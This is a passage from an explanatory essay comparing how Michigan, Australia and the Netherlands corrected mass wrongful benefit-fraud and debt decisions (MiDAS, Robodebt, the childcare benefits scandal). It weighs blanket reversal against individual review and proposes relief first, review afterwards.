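In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud, so only the fraud finding was wrong. Michigan's penalty for fraud was four times the overpayment, which meant that a person who had received $1,000 too much could owe another $4,000. The right correction is to cancel the $4,000 penalty and leave the $1,000 debt in place.

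An agency can often split a decision this way, reversing the usually wrong part for everyone and reviewing the rest case by case. That review would have mattered in Michigan because some of the overpayment findings may have been false too. In an interim count of 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had handled, 72% involved averaged quarterly wages, according to the state agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

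The review ended in August 2017, so the earliest errors could have gone uncorrected for almost four years. Appeals had settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, and the rest depended on the state's decision to review them.

The state refunded $20.8 million. By then it had taken money from people's wages and seized their tax refunds, as Government Technology reports. A refund can't undo the harm to a household that went without the money for years. The state also had a financial reason to be slow. The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* says the agency's penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and that observers connected the growth with MiDAS. Someone outside an institution should set the deadline for correcting errors that the institution profits from.

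### Robodebt's unlawful debts

Australia could reverse its decisions without reviewing each one because the method used to make them was faulty. Entitlement to benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, and a yearly average isn't evidence of that. A debt calculated only from the average had no legal basis, even if the person had been overpaid.

Under the cost rule, q was 100% for every debt of this kind, so checking a debt would not have helped decide whether to reverse it. The government would have needed payslips, often several years old, to find out who had owed money. It refunded what people had paid and reduced the remaining debts to zero. Some recipients may have owed part of the money, but nobody knows how many, because the refunds didn't depend on whether they owed anything.

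The scheme began in 2015 and the government announced the refunds in 2020, so some debts stood for about five years. Compensation has taken much longer. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes a first agreement in 2021, in which the government paid A$112 million in interest, including legal costs, and promised not to pursue invalid debts from certain class action members. SBS explains that this agreement didn't account for what a Royal Commission later uncovered about the scheme. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024.

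The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the additional compensation at A$475 million, with A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. About 125,000 people have registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so the compensation works out at an average of A$3,800 each. They can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments from about mid-2028.

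People could get a refund without proving that they owed nothing, but they had to register for compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that those who missed the deadline of 6 March 2026 would have no right to claim. The court later allowed late registrations until May. Like an appeal, a registration deadline leaves out people who don't act in time, and these can include those whom the scheme harmed most if they no longer open letters from the government.

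No settlement can undo the worst effects. SBS reports that the scheme left some people in extreme debt or without enough to eat, and that some died by suicide.

### The Dutch flat payment

Dutch officials wrongly stopped or reclaimed the childcare benefits of more than 40,000 parents, sometimes because of small irregularities in their paperwork. They also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could deny them a repayment plan.

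In mid-2020, officials checked a random sample of these labels. Of the 84 parents in the sample who had received childcare benefit, they found the label justified for only five, which left 94% unjustified. The government explained the test in answers printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2022), a record from the lower house of parliament. A label counted as justified only if the file held enough documents, the abuse was evident and officials had explained their reasons to the parent. In 53% of cases there weren't enough documents. The 94% measures how often the state could no longer defend the label, so some of those parents may have abused the system.

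Officials continued to check labels as parents applied for compensation. When they had judged all of the first 1,100 to be wrong, they stopped checking and treated every such label as wrong. At the sample's rate of 6%, about 66 of those labels would have been justified. The difference may be due to who applied, or to a rule that sent parents with a criminal conviction or a fine for a serious offence to a fuller review. Stopping was still sensible, because at most about 0.3% of similar labels were likely to be justified, by the 3/n rule for audits that find no cases (3 divided by 1,100).

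The Dutch government announced in December 2020 that every parent who passed a light test would get at least €30,000. For the test, officials searched their own systems for signs of mistreatment and sometimes telephoned the parent. According to the upper house's *Kenmerken Catshuisregeling Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021), parents who applied before 15 February 2021 would get their money by 1 May. They could keep it even if a fuller review found that they had no right to it, unless they had deliberately made a plainly false claim. Nextens' *Bijna 15.500 ouders hebben recht op Catshuisregeling* reports that almost 15,500 of 25,946 applicants had qualified by May.

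The government estimated that 2% to 5% of the payments went to people who weren't entitled to them. For 15,500 payments, that would be 310 to 775 people, who received €9 million to €23 million in total. They may have included some of 14 people who had appeared in earlier fraud investigations, although the government stressed that those people might also have been victims.

The test made far more mistakes in the other direction, by missing real victims. By the end of 2025, officials had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. The light test had missed about 14,740 of them, or one in three, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). When members of the Tweede Kamer asked about 1,500 such cases, the government replied that neither its systems nor the phone calls had shown that these parents were victims. An institution that searches only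 its own records will tend to miss people whose mistreatment it never recorded.

### The individual assessment

The Dutch government always intended parents to have a full assessment as well as the flat payment. In the assessment, a case worker goes through each year's benefits and hears the parent's account. The state pays material damages of 25% of the amount the parent lost. It also pays €500 for each half-year the problems lasted, and the total is at least €30,000. The half-years are counted up to the date of the decision, so each year of delay adds €1,000 to the calculation.

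Officials had completed 69,218 of these reviews by the end of 2025, including those that applicants had abandoned. The average award was €40,418. About 61% of the victims received no more than €30,000, so those among them who already had the flat payment got no more money from the assessment. But 1,864 parents received more than €90,000, and the flat payment alone would have left them far short.

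*Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the government's answers to parliament, reports that courts had ordered the redress agency to decide by a set date 17,937 times, and that the agency had missed the date 14,083 times. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still undecided. The agency had the equivalent of 2,320 full-time staff at the start of that year.

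By then the programme had cost about €6.9 billion. Only about €1.7 billion was compensation from the light test and the individual assessments. The programme also pays children and former partners, settles debts and covers its own running costs. Van Dam and colleagues concluded that the programme was much too slow and its running costs too high. The government had planned for 20,000 parents, but about 70,000 applied.

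Many errors had gone uncorrected for years. In a survey of affected parents in *Herijking hersteloperatie*, 35% said they received the first, possibly mistaken, demand for repayment before 2010. The authorities had demanded about €27,000 on average. Some parents had lost their homes after missing payments.

The redress programme can pay off a family's debt, but it can't give back the home they lost or the years they spent in poverty. It has helped to settle 18 bankruptcies, which clears the debts without restoring a failed business. 242 parents have used its emergency procedure for stopping evictions and seizures. Money also can't restore the time some affected families lost when their children were taken into care, although it is hard to establish how often the debts were the cause.

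### Blanket reversal or individual review

The most obvious advantage of reversing a whole class of decisions is speed. The Dutch government made its first flat payments within months, but took about five years to finish nearly all the individual assessments. Blanket reversal also puts the burden of proof on the institution. If the institution must justify each decision it wants to uphold, a missing file counts against it, since it should have kept the file, rather than against the person, as often happens in an individual review.

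Individual review is usually more accurate than blanket reversal, but not when nearly every decision is wrong. Of the 1,000 freezes in the earlier example, 930 are wrong and 70 are right. A reviewer who recognises 90% of the wrong ones, and never lifts a correct one, will still leave 93 innocent customers without their money. Reversing all 1,000 makes only 70 mistakes, by lifting the 70 correct freezes.

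Those mistakes may harm other people, however. Taxpayers fund undeserved compensation, and people who repaid a real debt may resent the state cancelling someone else's. The Dutch government accepted that such payments were hard to explain, but argued that they were unavoidable if victims were to get help quickly, and that a few cases of abuse were no reason to suspect everyone else.

Equal payments are also unfair when people's losses differ. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, one speaker complained that many people had received too much while those with very large losses were still waiting. In its response to Van Dam and colleagues, published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the government admits that the programme still wasn't doing enough for the people hit hardest.

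But individual review can also cause harm. The consultancy Berenschot warns in *Over het organiseren van herstel* that redress programmes sometimes cause more damage than they set out to repair. A parent who has already had to defend herself against a false accusation may have to produce receipts again to prove her losses.

Institutions can resolve part of the disagreement by deciding whether someone is a victim separately from how much they should get. Van Dam and colleagues point out that courts normally decide these in that order when awarding damages, and that the Dutch programme mixed the two. Evidence about a class is often enough to decide whether its members are victims, as it was for Robodebt. It can't show which of them lost a home, so larger claims need individual review.

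Blanket reversal is safer for debts than for account freezes, even when the error rate is the same. If a state cancels a debt that someone really owed, it loses at most that debt, and it may be able to claim the money again with proper evidence. But a bank that unfreezes stolen money may never recover it.

### Relief first, review afterwards

A mixed design tries to combine the speed of the first approach with the accuracy of the second. An institution could proceed as follows:

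1. It immediately stops collecting money or enforcing penalties across the whole class. This requires no finding about any individual.
2. It reverses each decision that it can't support with evidence by a fixed date.
3. It offers a modest payment without proof of loss, and assesses larger claims individually.

The first step, a pause, is worthwhile even at a fairly low q because it is easy to undo. If pausing a correct debt for three months costs the state $10, and collecting a wrong one in that time does $200 of harm, pausing is worthwhile whenever q is above about 5%. In Michigan, q was well above that in both groups.

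Deciding whether the relief should be recoverable is harder. A recoverable payment protects public money, but someone who has just escaped a false debt may be afraid to spend it. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that if a parent passed the light test and later turned out not to be a victim, it would assume its own staff had made a mistake and let the parent keep the money, unless there was evident abuse. At an error rate of 2% to 5%, this promise costs an average of €600 to €1,500 per €30,000 payment. A perfect extra check could save the state at most that much per payment, before counting any harm from the delay.

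The institution also has to decide who gets the slower review. Dutch parents could take the €30,000 and still have a full assessment, and only 3,337 of them stopped after the flat payment. They had little to lose by continuing. In the new Robodebt settlement, people must choose between a fixed payment and an assessment, which should reduce the number of assessments. But someone with large losses and rent to pay this month may choose the fixed payment because they can't wait until 2028.

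Generous relief also attracts people who weren't harmed, and they join the same queue. About 25,500 of the Dutch applicants whose cases were closed by the end of 2025 hadn't been recognized as victims, although some of them had withdrawn before a full assessment. In 2022, the government expected that more than 17,000 of those waiting would not be recognized. It told the Eerste Kamer (2022) that answering them earlier would shorten the time they could use support meant for victims. Earlier answers would also have freed case workers to help the parents who were still owed money. But a light test missed one victim in three, so a quick refusal is only safe if the person can easily get a second review.
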